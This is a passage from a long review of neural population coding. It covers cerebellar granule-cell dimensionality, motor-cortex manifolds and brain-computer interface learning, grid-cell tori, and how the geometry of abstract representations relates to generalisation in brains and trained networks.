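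Recordings from the cerebellum have been harder to reconcile with Marr and Albus. The review *Prediction signals in the cerebellum* describes several recordings in which granule cells responded densely and redundantly while animals behaved. Dense activity alone does not contradict the idea that the layer adds dimensions, because the coding level doesn't appear in the formula for the participation ratio. Even cells that fire half the time produce activity with many dimensions if they fire independently. Redundancy is a more serious problem because it means the cells are highly correlated, which reduces the number of dimensions.

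Lanore and colleagues (2021) recorded from hundreds of granule cell axons, the fibres that carry input to Purkinje cells, in mice that were moving spontaneously. The population's activity was high-dimensional, and different behavioural states, such as moving and resting, occupied perpendicular directions in activity space. This would let a readout respond in one state without interference from the other. The researchers concluded that the results match theories of pattern separation in the cerebellum.

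But *Granule cells reorient cortical manifolds to separate contexts but preserve their geometry* (Garcia-Garcia, Wójcik and colleagues, 2026) compared input and output more directly, by imaging granule cells together with neurons in premotor cortex that send signals towards them, while animals learned two skills with similar timing. For each skill, the granule cells kept the low-dimensional pattern of the cortical activity and did not expand it. They separated the two skills by turning the surfaces on which each skill's activity lay (the neural manifolds) in different directions.

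The two studies don't directly contradict each other, since spontaneous behaviour varies more than a practised movement and can fill more dimensions. Still, a random expansion with a high threshold should have added dimensions within each skill too. The preprint's result therefore counts against the original theory for practised movements, though it supports the idea that granule cells help keep different situations apart.

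### Why the best coding level depends on the task

Marr, Albus and most of their successors tested their ideas on tasks in which a readout sorts unrelated patterns into arbitrary categories. Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning*, point out that much of the cerebellum's work, such as controlling an arm, instead involves turning continuous signals into continuous commands, where similar inputs usually need similar outputs. For these tasks, they found that the best granule cell code is much denser than the classical theories predict.

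Learning spreads only between inputs that share active cells. If the code is very sparse, learning the right command for one arm position changes the command only for positions very close to it, and the animal has to practise all the others separately. With a denser code, each correction carries over to more of the nearby positions. When inputs are assigned to arbitrary categories, this carry-over causes errors, so a sparser code is better.

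This could explain why granule cells are densely active during movement while Kenyon cells are sparsely active, though the theory doesn't show that the cerebellum uses the best level of activity for its tasks. Xie and colleagues also found that a small number of inputs per cell works well for every task they considered, so a circuit could keep the same wiring and adjust only its thresholds or inhibition. The review *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* (2015) goes further and argues that poor generalisation is a serious drawback of sparse coding. It proposes that silent synapses and inhibitory neurons can provide the fast learning and large memory that others attribute to sparseness.

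A single circuit may be able to change how much it generalises. In *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, flies received a shock with odour A and with odour B, but not with the two mixed together, which is an XOR problem. After one round of training, flies avoided the mixture as if it were A or B. After five rounds, they chose the mixture but still avoided A and B. The researchers suggest that the APL neuron adjusts its inhibition to the task, shifting the fly from generalising towards discriminating. Dopamine neurons that signal punishment also inhibit the APL neuron, so the fly has at least one way to adjust its coding level as it learns.

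## The view that a few shared variables drive the population

The motor cortex activity that granule cells received during practised movements already had few dimensions. Researchers find this so often in motor cortex that many treat patterns shared across cells, rather than the cells themselves, as the basic units of its activity. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2017) call these patterns neural modes. Each mode is a fixed pattern of correlated activity across the population, and in their model a few modes generate movement as their strengths change over time. The strength of a mode at any moment is called a latent variable because it affects the firing of many neurons but no electrode measures it directly.

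On this view, a cell responds to the direction, speed and force of a movement because it receives a mixture of several latent variables, and that mixture need not serve any function. Neighbouring cells receive the same variables in different proportions.

### Three neurons and two latent variables

Suppose two latent variables, x and y, set the firing rates of three neurons, in spikes per second:

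- A = 10 + 4x + 2y
- B = 10 + 2x + 6y
- C = 10 − 2x + 4y

The table gives the rates at four moments in a movement.

| Moment | x | y | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 18 | 24 | 16 |

All three neurons would show mixed selectivity for x and y if tested one at a time. But C always equals B − A + 10, so the population's activity always lies on a plane in activity space. It would still lie on a plane if we added more neurons that responded linearly to x and y.

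The plane is a simple example of a neural manifold, a low-dimensional surface in activity space on which the population's activity stays. (An object manifold, by contrast, is the set of responses to all versions of one object.) *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) describes a single neuron's activity as a one-dimensional projection of the population's activity.

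The neurons mix x and y linearly, but they can still mix the experimenter's variables nonlinearly. If y rises only when picture A appears under rule 1, all three neurons have nonlinear mixed selectivity for picture and rule. The population still spans only two dimensions, whereas if neurons mixed variables to gain dimensions, we would expect many different nonlinear mixtures. The example also has more neurons than variables, which is the reverse of superposition.

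If each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of two shared variables, x and y, recordings can identify the plane that the population's activity lies in but not the variables themselves. Replacing x and y with x + y and x − y, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves every firing rate unchanged. So an axis that principal component analysis finds is not necessarily a signal the brain uses.

### Shared patterns across movements

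If a few modes are the building blocks of movement, motor cortex should reuse them across tasks. Gallego and colleagues tested this in 2018 by recording from the hand area of primary motor cortex in three monkeys, with 45 to 91 units per session. In some sessions the monkeys did several wrist tasks, such as pushing without moving, moving freely or moving against an elastic load. In others they squeezed a tube or picked up a ball and dropped it.

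The activity of single units changed a lot between tasks. The average correlation between a unit's activity in one task and in another was 0.15 for the wrist tasks and 0.11 for the grasping tasks. The researchers then used principal component analysis to find a 12-dimensional manifold for each task, which accounted for about 73% of the variance, and compared the manifolds' orientations.

They measured the difference in orientation with principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one manifold and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among the remaining perpendicular directions, and so on. The first three averaged 8°, 11° and 15°. These were below the thresholds for a significantly small angle, which were 31°, 39° and 45° in artificial data without the real correlations between neurons. One task's manifold also captured 83% as much of the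 variance in another task's activity as the other task's own manifold did.

The modes' activity was also partly shared across tasks. In a demixed principal component analysis of the wrist tasks, modes whose activity did not depend on the task captured 59% of the variance in one monkey and 66% in another. This is good evidence that the population's structure is more stable than the tuning of its cells, but all the tasks involved the arm and hand, so similar movements could explain some of the stability.

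The result may not extend far beyond primary motor cortex. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* compares the number of dimensions that population activity occupies in each task with the number it occupies across all tasks. The two numbers are equal if the tasks share one manifold, and the combined number is the sum of the individual ones if the manifolds are perpendicular. The paper reports that manifolds changed substantially between tasks in dorsal premotor cortex but not in primary motor or somatosensory cortex.

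### Asking monkeys for new patterns

Recordings do not show which activity patterns an animal could have produced but didn't. To test this, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used a brain-computer interface that let two monkeys steer a cursor to one of eight targets with the activity of 85 to 91 units in primary motor cortex. The researchers knew exactly how each unit affected the cursor and could change that mapping.

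Each day they estimated a ten-dimensional manifold from the way the units varied together. Their decoder converted the units' activity into ten factors, one for each dimension of the manifold, and then the factors into cursor velocity. A within-manifold change shuffled the factors before the second step, while an outside-manifold change shuffled the units before the first step.

In the three-neuron example, suppose x moves the cursor right and y moves it up. Swapping the roles of x and y is a within-manifold change. To move right, the monkey now needs x = 0 and y = 1, which gives rates of 12, 16 and 14, a pattern the neurons can already produce. Swapping the wires from A and B is an outside-manifold change. To send the decoder the input it used to receive when x was 1, the neurons would have to fire at 12, 14 and 8. But on the plane, C must be 12 when A is 12 and B is 14. Activity on the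 plane can still move the cursor after the swap, so control is harder but not impossible.

The monkeys had 400 or 600 trials to adapt. They regained good control in the 42 sessions with within-manifold changes but stayed impaired in the more than 50 sessions with outside-manifold changes. When the original decoder returned after a within-manifold change, the monkeys were briefly worse at using it, a sign that they had learned something. They showed no such aftereffect after an outside-manifold change.

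Sadtler and colleagues matched the two kinds of change on how much they initially hurt performance, how far the new decoder was from the old one, and how much individual units would need to alter their tuning. For the first monkey, the outside-manifold changes left a larger space of possible solutions to search. The researchers removed this difference for the second monkey and got the same result.

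The experiment by Sadtler and colleagues is the best evidence that the manifold in motor cortex reflects a limit on what the circuit can do, because the manifold they estimated at the start of a session predicted what the monkey could learn later that day. It is weaker evidence about the manifold's exact size, since their best estimate of its dimensionality ranged from 4 to 16 across days and they make no claim about the true number. The same laboratories later found that over a few hours monkeys kept a fixed repertoire of activity patterns and only linked them to different movements, even though this was not the best strategy.

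Emily Oby and her colleagues (2019) gave monkeys several days of practice instead. The animals began to produce patterns that the recorded population had not shown before, and these let them control the cursor. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that the experiment established a causal link between the new patterns and the new behaviour. The link is unusually clear with an interface because only the recorded activity moves the cursor. The manifold therefore seems to limit learning over hours, while longer practice can change it.

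### The ring and the torus

Some manifolds are curved, which makes the word "dimension" ambiguous. A head-direction cell fires when an animal's head points in the cell's preferred direction. As the head turns through a full circle, the activity of a population of these cells traces a closed loop. The loop's intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but its embedding dimension is at least two and may be much higher.

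The Transmitter illustrates the distinction with a paper crane folded from a printed page. Principal component analysis would find the crane's three dimensions, but we'd have to unfold it into two to read the text. So finding many dimensions in large recordings of cortical activity does not by itself rule out that a few latent variables drive it.

*Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports a ring in recordings from head-direction areas of the mouse, found without using the animal's measured head direction. The ring appeared both while the mice foraged and during REM sleep. In *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network*, position on the ring could replace real head direction because both gave equivalent tuning curves in waking mice. During REM sleep, the position on the ring keeps drifting, although the system is disengaged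 from the outside world.

A grid cell fires at places that form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in one module share the spacing and orientation of this pattern, but their patterns are shifted relative to one another. If a rat walks far enough in either of two directions, the whole module returns to its starting activity. The module's possible activity states therefore form a torus, like the surface of a doughnut.

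Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested whether the activity of grid cells in three rats forms a torus. They recorded 7,671 units and identified six modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. Their test places a ball around each point in activity space, enlarges all the balls together, and records which holes last longest. A torus is one connected piece with two loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this signature while the rats foraged in an open box, and also on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the grids of individual cells. Five modules showed it in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. The module that lacked it in both had only 72 cells, perhaps too few for the test to detect it.

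The torus in waking rats is weak evidence about the circuit because, as *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* explains, the symmetry of the grid maps already leads us to expect one. Sleep is a better test because the rat is not moving through space. So is running on a wheel with the head fixed, and *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice that did this. Running on a wheel is one-dimensional, so the second dimension of the torus did not come from the movement.

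These results fit the theory that grid cells form a continuous attractor, a network whose connections allow only a continuous family of self-sustaining patterns. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus, so connections between grid cells may not be the whole explanation.

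Mixed selectivity also changes the manifold. Gardner and colleagues at first left out grid cells that also responded to head direction, partly because the extra tuning might distort the torus. The study of running mice describes a three-dimensional torus for such cells, as we'd expect if a third latent variable were added to the two for position.

### Simple tasks and few dimensions

Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, surveyed 20 experiments in which a few dimensions captured much of the activity, in one case 12 dimensions for 993 units. They argue that the low dimensionality may result from how simple the tasks were. A population's average activity changes smoothly, so if a task is short and varies in only a few ways, the activity can reach few dimensions.

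Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, turned the argument into a bound. For each task variable, such as time or reach direction, L is the range it covers in the experiment, and λ is roughly how far it must change before the population's activity looks appreciably different. The neural task complexity is

NTC = C × (L₁ × L₂ × …) / (λ₁ × λ₂ × …)

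where C is a constant that the theory supplies. They proved that the participation ratio of the averaged activity cannot exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller.

They applied it to a monkey reaching in eight directions. A reach lasted 600 milliseconds, and activity changed appreciably over 126 milliseconds. Direction covers a full circle, or 6.28 radians, and activity changed appreciably over 1.82 radians (about 104°). With two variables C is 2/π, or about 0.64, so

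NTC = 0.64 × (600 × 6.28) / (126 × 1.82) ≈ 10.5

The measured participation ratio was 7.1, from 109 neurons. For a second monkey, the bound was 8.6 and the measured value was 4.6, from 42 neurons. When the researchers analysed slices of the data, either one direction over time or all directions at one moment, discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons made little difference. They predict that the participation ratio would not exceed the bound even in a recording of all 500 million or so neurons in a macaque's motor cortex, as long as the other neurons resemble those already recorded.

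Finding few dimensions in a simple task is therefore poor evidence for a few latent variables. Gao and colleagues conclude that motor cortex activity was as complex as the task and the smoothness of the activity allowed. That seems slightly too strong, because the two measured values are only 68% and 53% of their bounds, whereas a random smooth manifold would reach its bound. The bound also depends on the neurons as well as the task, since λ comes from the neurons. In the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, Ganguli says that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and the way the brain encodes it.

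For a task with a fixed set of separate conditions, the NTC is the number of conditions. The estimated dimensionality of prefrontal activity in the two-object memory task reached this limit. The same limit applies to artificial networks. Recording a network's responses to 50 inputs will reveal at most 50 dimensions, however many units it has. Researchers who find manifolds inside language models therefore need to check how much of the shape comes from their choice of inputs.

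Gao and Ganguli also explain why recording about a hundred neurons out of millions can be enough. If the manifold is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes, the number of neurons needed to recover its shape grows only with the logarithm of the NTC. Random orientation means that most neurons carry a bit of every latent variable. If only a few specialised cells carried one of the variables, a small sample could miss it. In motor cortex, Gallego and colleagues found that most units contributed to every mode, and that 60% of the units gave nearly the same modes as all of them.

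### A constraint or a summary

Principal component analysis will find a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, in almost any smooth set of averaged responses. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* gives two possible reasons: most experiments are themselves low-dimensional, or structured connections within the network limit its activity. If the circuit imposes the manifold, it should persist when the task or the inputs change, whereas a manifold that merely summarises the data should change with them. A manifold imposed by the circuit should also predict which activity patterns the animal will struggle to produce.

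The bound offers one way to tell these apart. Gao and colleagues argue that we can infer a circuit constraint beyond smooth activity only when the measured dimensionality is far below both the number of neurons and the NTC. Their reaching data did not meet this standard. Sleep recordings, which remove the task, and brain-computer interface experiments, which require activity outside it, are stronger tests. They give strong evidence of a constraint in head-direction and grid cells, and good evidence in motor cortex over a few hours. Nobody has run an equivalent test on the prefrontal cells that first drew attention to nonlinear mixing.

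A more direct test would be to push a population off its manifold and see whether it returns. Fehrman and Meliza (2025), in *Model Predictive Control on the Neural Manifold*, point out that many tools for finding manifolds are correlational. They propose steering a circuit's latent activity with sensory inputs that a computer adjusts continuously. So far they have done this only in a simulated network of spiking neurons.

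## The view that geometry trades flexibility against generalisation

Stefano Fusi, Mattia Rigotti and others had argued that mixed selectivity adds useful dimensions to population activity. Extra dimensions let a readout learn any grouping of familiar conditions, but they make it harder to apply what it learned in some conditions to others. Because of this trade-off, these researchers later turned to how conditions are arranged in activity space, and they argue that some arrangements give a population most of the flexibility and most of the generalisation.

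### A cube and eight unrelated points

Suppose colour, shape and size each take two values, which makes eight conditions. Each of three neurons signals a different variable by firing one unit above or below its average rate, so the conditions form the corners of a cube. A readout trained to tell red from blue using only small objects puts its boundary between two opposite faces, and the same boundary separates red from blue among large objects. Kaufman and colleagues point out that linear mixed selectivity has this advantage too, because the direction that codes for one variable stays the same whatever values the other variables take. If the cube is rotated so that every neuron responds to a linear mixture of the variables, a readout trained in the same way works just as well.

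But a linear readout of the cube can produce only seven of the 35 balanced dichotomies. These are the three single variables and four majority votes, such as "at least two of red, square and large". It can't produce parity, which is whether an odd number of the variables take their higher value. A parity readout must separate each corner from its three neighbours, and no flat boundary gets more than six of the eight corners right.

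A population of eight neurons that each fire in a different condition has the opposite strengths. Its eight points span seven dimensions, the most they can, and a readout can produce all 35 dichotomies by giving positive weights to the cells on one side and negative weights to the rest. But if the readout is trained to report colour on only six of the conditions, the cells for the other two never fire during training, so their weights stay at zero and the readout performs at chance on those two conditions. Eight points placed at random in the activity space of a large population behave much the same way.

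### Measuring transfer

Bernardi and colleagues measured cross-condition generalisation by withholding whole conditions from a decoder's training, whereas the usual test withholds only some trials of each condition. For each dichotomy of their eight conditions, they trained a linear decoder on three conditions from each side, tested it on the remaining two, and averaged its accuracy over all 16 choices of held-out pair. They call a variable abstract if this average is significantly higher than it would be with the conditions at random places in activity space.

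Their other measure, the parallelism score, does not use a decoder. For colour, one arrow runs from the average activity for a small red square to that for a small blue square, and three more arrows join the other red and blue pairs. The score is the average cosine of the angles between the four arrows. It is 1 for a cube and close to 0 for random points in a large population. The researchers did not assume they knew the right pairs, so they tried all 24 ways of matching the four red stimuli with the four blue ones and kept the highest score.

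Parallel arrows usually mean good transfer but don't guarantee it. If red and blue are far apart for small objects and close together for large ones, the arrows can be perfectly parallel even though noise blurs the two colours for large objects. The score depends only on average activity, so it doesn't measure the noise.

Combining the two invented populations can give both flexibility and generalisation. In the table, the three cube cells fire as before, and each condition also has a private cell that fires only in that condition, at the strength given. Every cell has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The readout weights each cell by the difference between its average rates for the two groups. For colour, it is trained on six conditions and tested on the other two, a red and a blue object of the same shape and size.

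| Population | Parallelism score for colour | Accuracy for colour in unseen conditions | Accuracy for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube cells only | 1 | 98% | 50% |
| Cube cells and private cells at strength 1 | 0.67 | 97% | 76% |
| Cube cells and private cells at strength 2 | 0.33 | 94% | 92% |
| Private cells at strength 2 only | 0 | 50% | 92% |

At strength 1, the private cells add less than a third as much variance as the cube cells, yet parity becomes readable and colour still transfers. With half the noise, accuracy for parity would be 92% and colour would transfer almost perfectly. This gain requires more cells and more firing. Bernardi and colleagues also found in simulations that transfer and shattering dimensionality both stay high under a wide range of distortions.

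### Monkeys that inferred a hidden context

They looked for this geometry in two monkeys that had learned to switch between two sets of rules. In each trial a monkey held down a button and saw one of four familiar pictures. It had to release the button for two of the pictures and keep holding for the other two. A correct response earned a reward for two of the pictures, but for the other two it only avoided a time-out and a repeat of the trial. After 50 to 70 trials the context changed without warning, which reversed the correct action for all four pictures and the reward for two of them. The four pictures and two contexts gave eight conditions.

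After a change, the monkeys usually got the first picture wrong. They then did better than chance on each of the other pictures the first time it appeared in the new context, so they were not relearning each picture separately.

The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region involved in evaluating outcomes. They analysed two 900-millisecond windows, one ending just as the picture began to affect the neurons and the other starting then. In the earlier window, "value" (rewarded or not) and "action" refer to the previous trial.

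| Area | Abstract variables before the response to the picture | Shattering dimensionality | Abstract variables after the picture | Shattering dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | Context, value | 0.70 | Context, value, action | 0.88 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | Context, value, action | 0.75 | Value, action | 0.89 |
| Anterior cingulate | Context, value, action | 0.74 | Value, action, and context weakly | 0.88 |

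A decoder could read most of the 35 dichotomies in every area, but very few transferred to unseen conditions. In dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, after the picture appeared, a decoder identified the context about 90% of the time when trained on all the conditions, but was at chance on conditions left out of its training. At about this time, the monkey had to combine picture and context nonlinearly to choose its action, and Bernardi and colleagues suggest that this mixing may have disrupted the transfer. They had too little data to examine the brief interval in which the monkey made its decision.

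A shattering dimensionality of 0.88 does not by itself rule out a cube. On a noiseless cube, the best linear readouts classify all eight conditions correctly for seven dichotomies, seven conditions for 24, and six for four, which gives an average accuracy of 0.89. Better evidence comes from 100 simulated noisy cuboids per area, with side lengths adjusted to match the recorded transfer of context, value and action. The recorded shattering dimensionality was higher than in every simulation. Unlike real noise, though, the simulated noise was equal in all directions, so the shape of the noise could account for part of the gap.

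Transfer of context was also worse when the monkeys made mistakes. It fell by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in anterior cingulate cortex, all statistically significant. Ordinary decoding of context did not fall significantly, which the researchers take as a sign that errors relate to the geometry and not to whether the information is present. But decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 on average, almost as much as transfer in the two frontal areas, and these estimates were about three times as uncertain. The data therefore can't show that the monkeys kept the information and lost only its format.

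Another limitation is that the held-out conditions were new to the decoder but not to the monkeys, which had seen all eight many times. The monkeys could also have inferred the right responses from a memorised table of trial sequences, without any abstract representation of context. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to use the geometry to predict how an animal behaves in situations new to it.

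### Human hippocampal neurons before and after inference

Bernardi and colleagues started recording only after the monkeys had mastered the task. Courellis and colleagues (2024) recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 epilepsy patients, some of whom learned a similar task during the recordings. In this task, each picture had a correct response (left or right) and a reward of 5 or 25 cents, both of which depended on a hidden context (*The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' own summary).

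When patients could infer the new responses after a change of context, the hippocampus represented both the context and the pictures in an abstract format. The other five areas did not show this effect. Patients who learned the rules from instructions developed the same geometry as those who discovered them, so the geometry doesn't require long practice.

Successful patients differed from unsuccessful ones both in whether they represented the context at all and in the format of the representation. The comparison therefore links inference to the hippocampus but does not separate the effect of geometry from that of information. It also does not explain why the monkeys had abstract representations in frontal areas. The monkeys' extensive training is one possible reason, but the two studies also recorded from different parts of frontal cortex.

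Later results from human neurons are mixed. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded hippocampal neurons while people chased prey in a virtual game. The cells mixed the positions of the player, the prey and a predator with the direction of gaze, and the researchers argue that the geometry lets the code generalise across position and gaze. But *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* reports no effect of context in the medial temporal lobe when people learned and recalled stories. In the stories, however, context was only the setting, whereas in the task of Courellis and colleagues it changed the correct response to every picture. A cell that responds to a person the same way in every story would also help a readout recognise that person in a new one.

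### How prefrontal geometry changes with learning

If flexibility matters most before an animal knows a task's rules, the geometry should change as the animal learns them. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) tested this by recording 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys from the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape, and only the XOR of the two predicted a reward. A blue square or a green diamond was rewarded, but a blue diamond or a green square was not.

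At first, colour, shape and their XOR were all decodable, and the neurons' selectivity looked randomly mixed. Over about five weeks, colour and shape became harder to decode, but the XOR did not. Shattering dimensionality fell, and the share of variance along the largest principal component rose from 47% to 58%. The cells moved towards a pattern in which most responded only to the XOR. The researchers show that this pattern uses the least firing for a given level of performance, which is close to the energy argument for specialised cells.

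A population that represents only the XOR is less flexible than one whose responses form a cube. Suppose we train a readout to report colour using only squares. It learns that "rewarded" means blue, but rewarded diamonds are green, so it gets every diamond wrong. Transfer below chance is therefore a sign that a population represents a combination of variables but not the individual variables.

A signal that anticipates reward would also look like an abstract XOR. To address this, the experiment added two new colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rules as blue and green. While only the colour was visible, a monkey could know which rule applied but not whether a reward was coming. Early in learning, a cell's preference between the two rules in one colour pair did not predict its preference in the other (a correlation of −0.15, not significant). By the end the correlation was 0.37,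 and a decoder trained on one pair worked on the other about as well as ordinary decoding allowed. This is better evidence that the population learned an abstract rule, but it comes from only two monkeys, and several comparisons are only just significant on one-sided tests.

This result seems to conflict with the finding from the two-object memory task, in which dimensionality was highest when monkeys answered correctly. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys saw the whole task from the first day and always had to ignore the same feature, whereas many laboratories teach a task in parts or switch between blocks in which different information matters. Training in parts or blocks may favour keeping more variables available. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet trained animals on the same task both ways and compared the results.

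*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder, 2024) reports a similar reduction within each trial of a task that monkeys had already learned. Two monkeys judged whether two displays had the same number of dots before a coloured cue told them whether to release a bar or keep holding it. Some of the 691 prefrontal neurons first represented the two numbers. The population then represented only "same" or "different", in a few dimensions and regardless of the numbers. Because the monkeys did not yet know which action they would need, this signal can't be a plan to move. Of the 117 cells selective for the decision, 68 were selective for nothing else, so the abstract signal did not come entirely from mixed cells.

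Learning can also separate representations. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, discusses recordings by Sun and colleagues of thousands of hippocampal neurons in mice on a virtual track. By the end of training, the mice had orthogonal codes that distinguished the task's outcomes. Such codes prevent confusion between outcomes but allow little transfer of learning from one to another.

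Differences in the animals' strategies complicate all these comparisons. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* argues that animals can perform equally well by memorising responses or by exploiting the structure of a task, and that prefrontal geometry reveals which they did. With only two monkeys per study, results could differ between laboratories because the individual animals differed.

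*Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* provides some evidence that does not rely on comparing animals. High-frequency stimulation that interfered with the cerebellum's output raised the dimensionality of activity in motor cortex and reduced its cross-condition generalisation. The paper illustrates the link with a ring. If the ring lies flat, a decoder that learns to separate top from bottom on the left half also works on the right half, but if the ring bends out of the plane, the decoder may fail there.

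### Why trained networks develop abstract geometry

In an artificial network, researchers can choose the tasks and see how the geometry changes. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 dichotomies, or ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four. Decoders could read all of them almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, but only the decoders for the two reported dichotomies worked on digits left out of the decoders' training. A written 1 looks nothing like a 3, so this geometry must have come from the tasks rather than the images.

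Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, worked out how many tasks a network needs for abstract representations to emerge. They mixed five continuous variables into a sparse, nonlinear code with a participation ratio of about 190, then trained a second network on this code to perform a number of yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they drew a random flat boundary through the space of the five variables, and the correct answer depended on which side an input fell.

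When the network learned one task, the activity in its last hidden layer collapsed onto a line. Two tasks produced a two-dimensional, abstract code, and with five or more tasks the network represented all five variables abstractly. Intuitively, each task needs a weighted sum of the variables that a linear output unit can read from the hidden layer, and five different sums are enough to recover five variables. The one-task result also matches the recordings by Wójcik and colleagues, whose monkeys learned a single rule and ended up with a neural population that mostly represented one variable.

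The tasks in this model favour a linear code because their boundaries are flat in the variables that the researchers later tested. Training on tasks like parity would do less to make a network's representations of colour or shape transferable. The theory is also hard to check in animals because, as Johnston and Fusi note, almost nobody has recorded from animals performing more than a couple of distinct tasks.

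*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) found the same threshold in recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Transformers generalised almost perfectly whenever there were at least as many tasks as variables. Recurrent networks improved abruptly at that point when there were few variables and more gradually when there were many. Adding noise during training lowered the recurrent networks' accuracy on the training tasks to just over 90% but made their representations more abstract.

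These results concern networks at the end of training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how abstraction changes along the way, using two binary variables, shape and colour. Their measure is the cosine between the shape arrow for red objects and the shape arrow for blue ones, which is the parallelism score for this case. If ν is the strength of the interaction (XOR) signal divided by the strength of the shape signal, then

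cosine = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

For a linear network with one hidden layer, they proved that the cosine at the end of training is

(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the ratio in the inputs and ν_y the ratio in the target outputs. The cosine reaches 1 if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction signal. If both ratios are 0.5, it ends at 0.33.

The initial scale of the weights changes how abstract the network becomes during training, but not this endpoint. Each signal at first grows exponentially, and in this example the interaction signal grows at a quarter of the shape signal's rate. If the weights start small, the shape signal gets far ahead before it levels off, and the interaction signal catches up later. If both signals start with equal strength, measured relative to the penalty on the readout's weights, the solution gives a peak cosine of about 0.90 for a starting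 strength of 0.01 and about 0.39 for a starting strength of 1. In both cases the cosine then falls to 0.33. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore have very different geometry partway through training, even if their final geometry is the same.

The proof assumes that the readout is always optimal and the data are symmetrical, but Yang and colleagues extended the theory to deeper and nonlinear networks. Depth makes representations more abstract, whereas applying a nonlinear function to a layer makes them less abstract. They found evidence for the effect of nonlinearity in DINOv3, a vision model, and Gemma 4, a language model.

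Cross-condition generalisation carries over directly to such models. Researchers often train a linear probe (a linear readout of a network's activity) to detect a concept in one kind of text, then use it on another kind. The approach depends on the concept having the same direction in both, in the way that the arrow from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the arrow from "man" to "woman". If the noise is roughly bell-shaped, Yang and colleagues show that the probe's error rate in the new setting is about

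Φ(−(length of the new arrow × cosine) / (2σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the noise along the probe's direction. In the invented population with private cells at strength 1, the arrow is 2.45 units long and the cosine is 0.67. A probe trained on a single red–blue pair would make about 5% errors on another pair, compared with 3% for the readout in the table, which trained on three pairs. In Gemma 4 and DINOv3, removing the nonlinear function made probes transfer better, so it matters whether a researcher reads a layer before or after that step.

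## Whether neurons within one cortical area fall into groups

Most measures of geometry don't depend on which neuron does what, so researchers look for specialisation in the neurons' response profiles instead. The profiles should form clumps if neurons specialise, and one continuous cloud if each neuron mixes variables in its own way. Clumps don't prove pure selectivity, since a group of neurons could share the same mixture, but a theory of dedicated cells for each job predicts both clumps and pure selectivity.

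### How to test for groups

One test treats each neuron's response profile as an arrow and measures the angle to the nearest other arrow. If neurons fall into groups, these angles will be smaller than if the arrows pointed at random. For example, the arrows for 36 hypothetical neurons recorded in two conditions all lie in a plane. If they point at random, the nearest neighbour is about 5° away on average. If they form four groups, each spread over 9°, the average falls to about half a degree.

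Arrows can also bunch together without forming groups. If most neurons in an area respond strongly to one variable, their arrows crowd around its axis. A fairer comparison is with random neurons drawn from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same mean and covariance as the data, so that it is stretched in the same directions.

Clustering algorithms need the same safeguard, because they will divide any cloud into groups. The silhouette score measures how good a division is. For each neuron, a is the average distance to the rest of its group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The neuron's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, and the silhouette score is the average over all neurons. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, while a neuron on the border between two groups scores 0. But a single Gaussian cloud stretched along a line and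 cut in half scores about 0.55, although it contains no groups. A score is therefore evidence of groups only if it is higher than the scores of matched Gaussian clouds divided by the same algorithm.

### Conflicting results in rats

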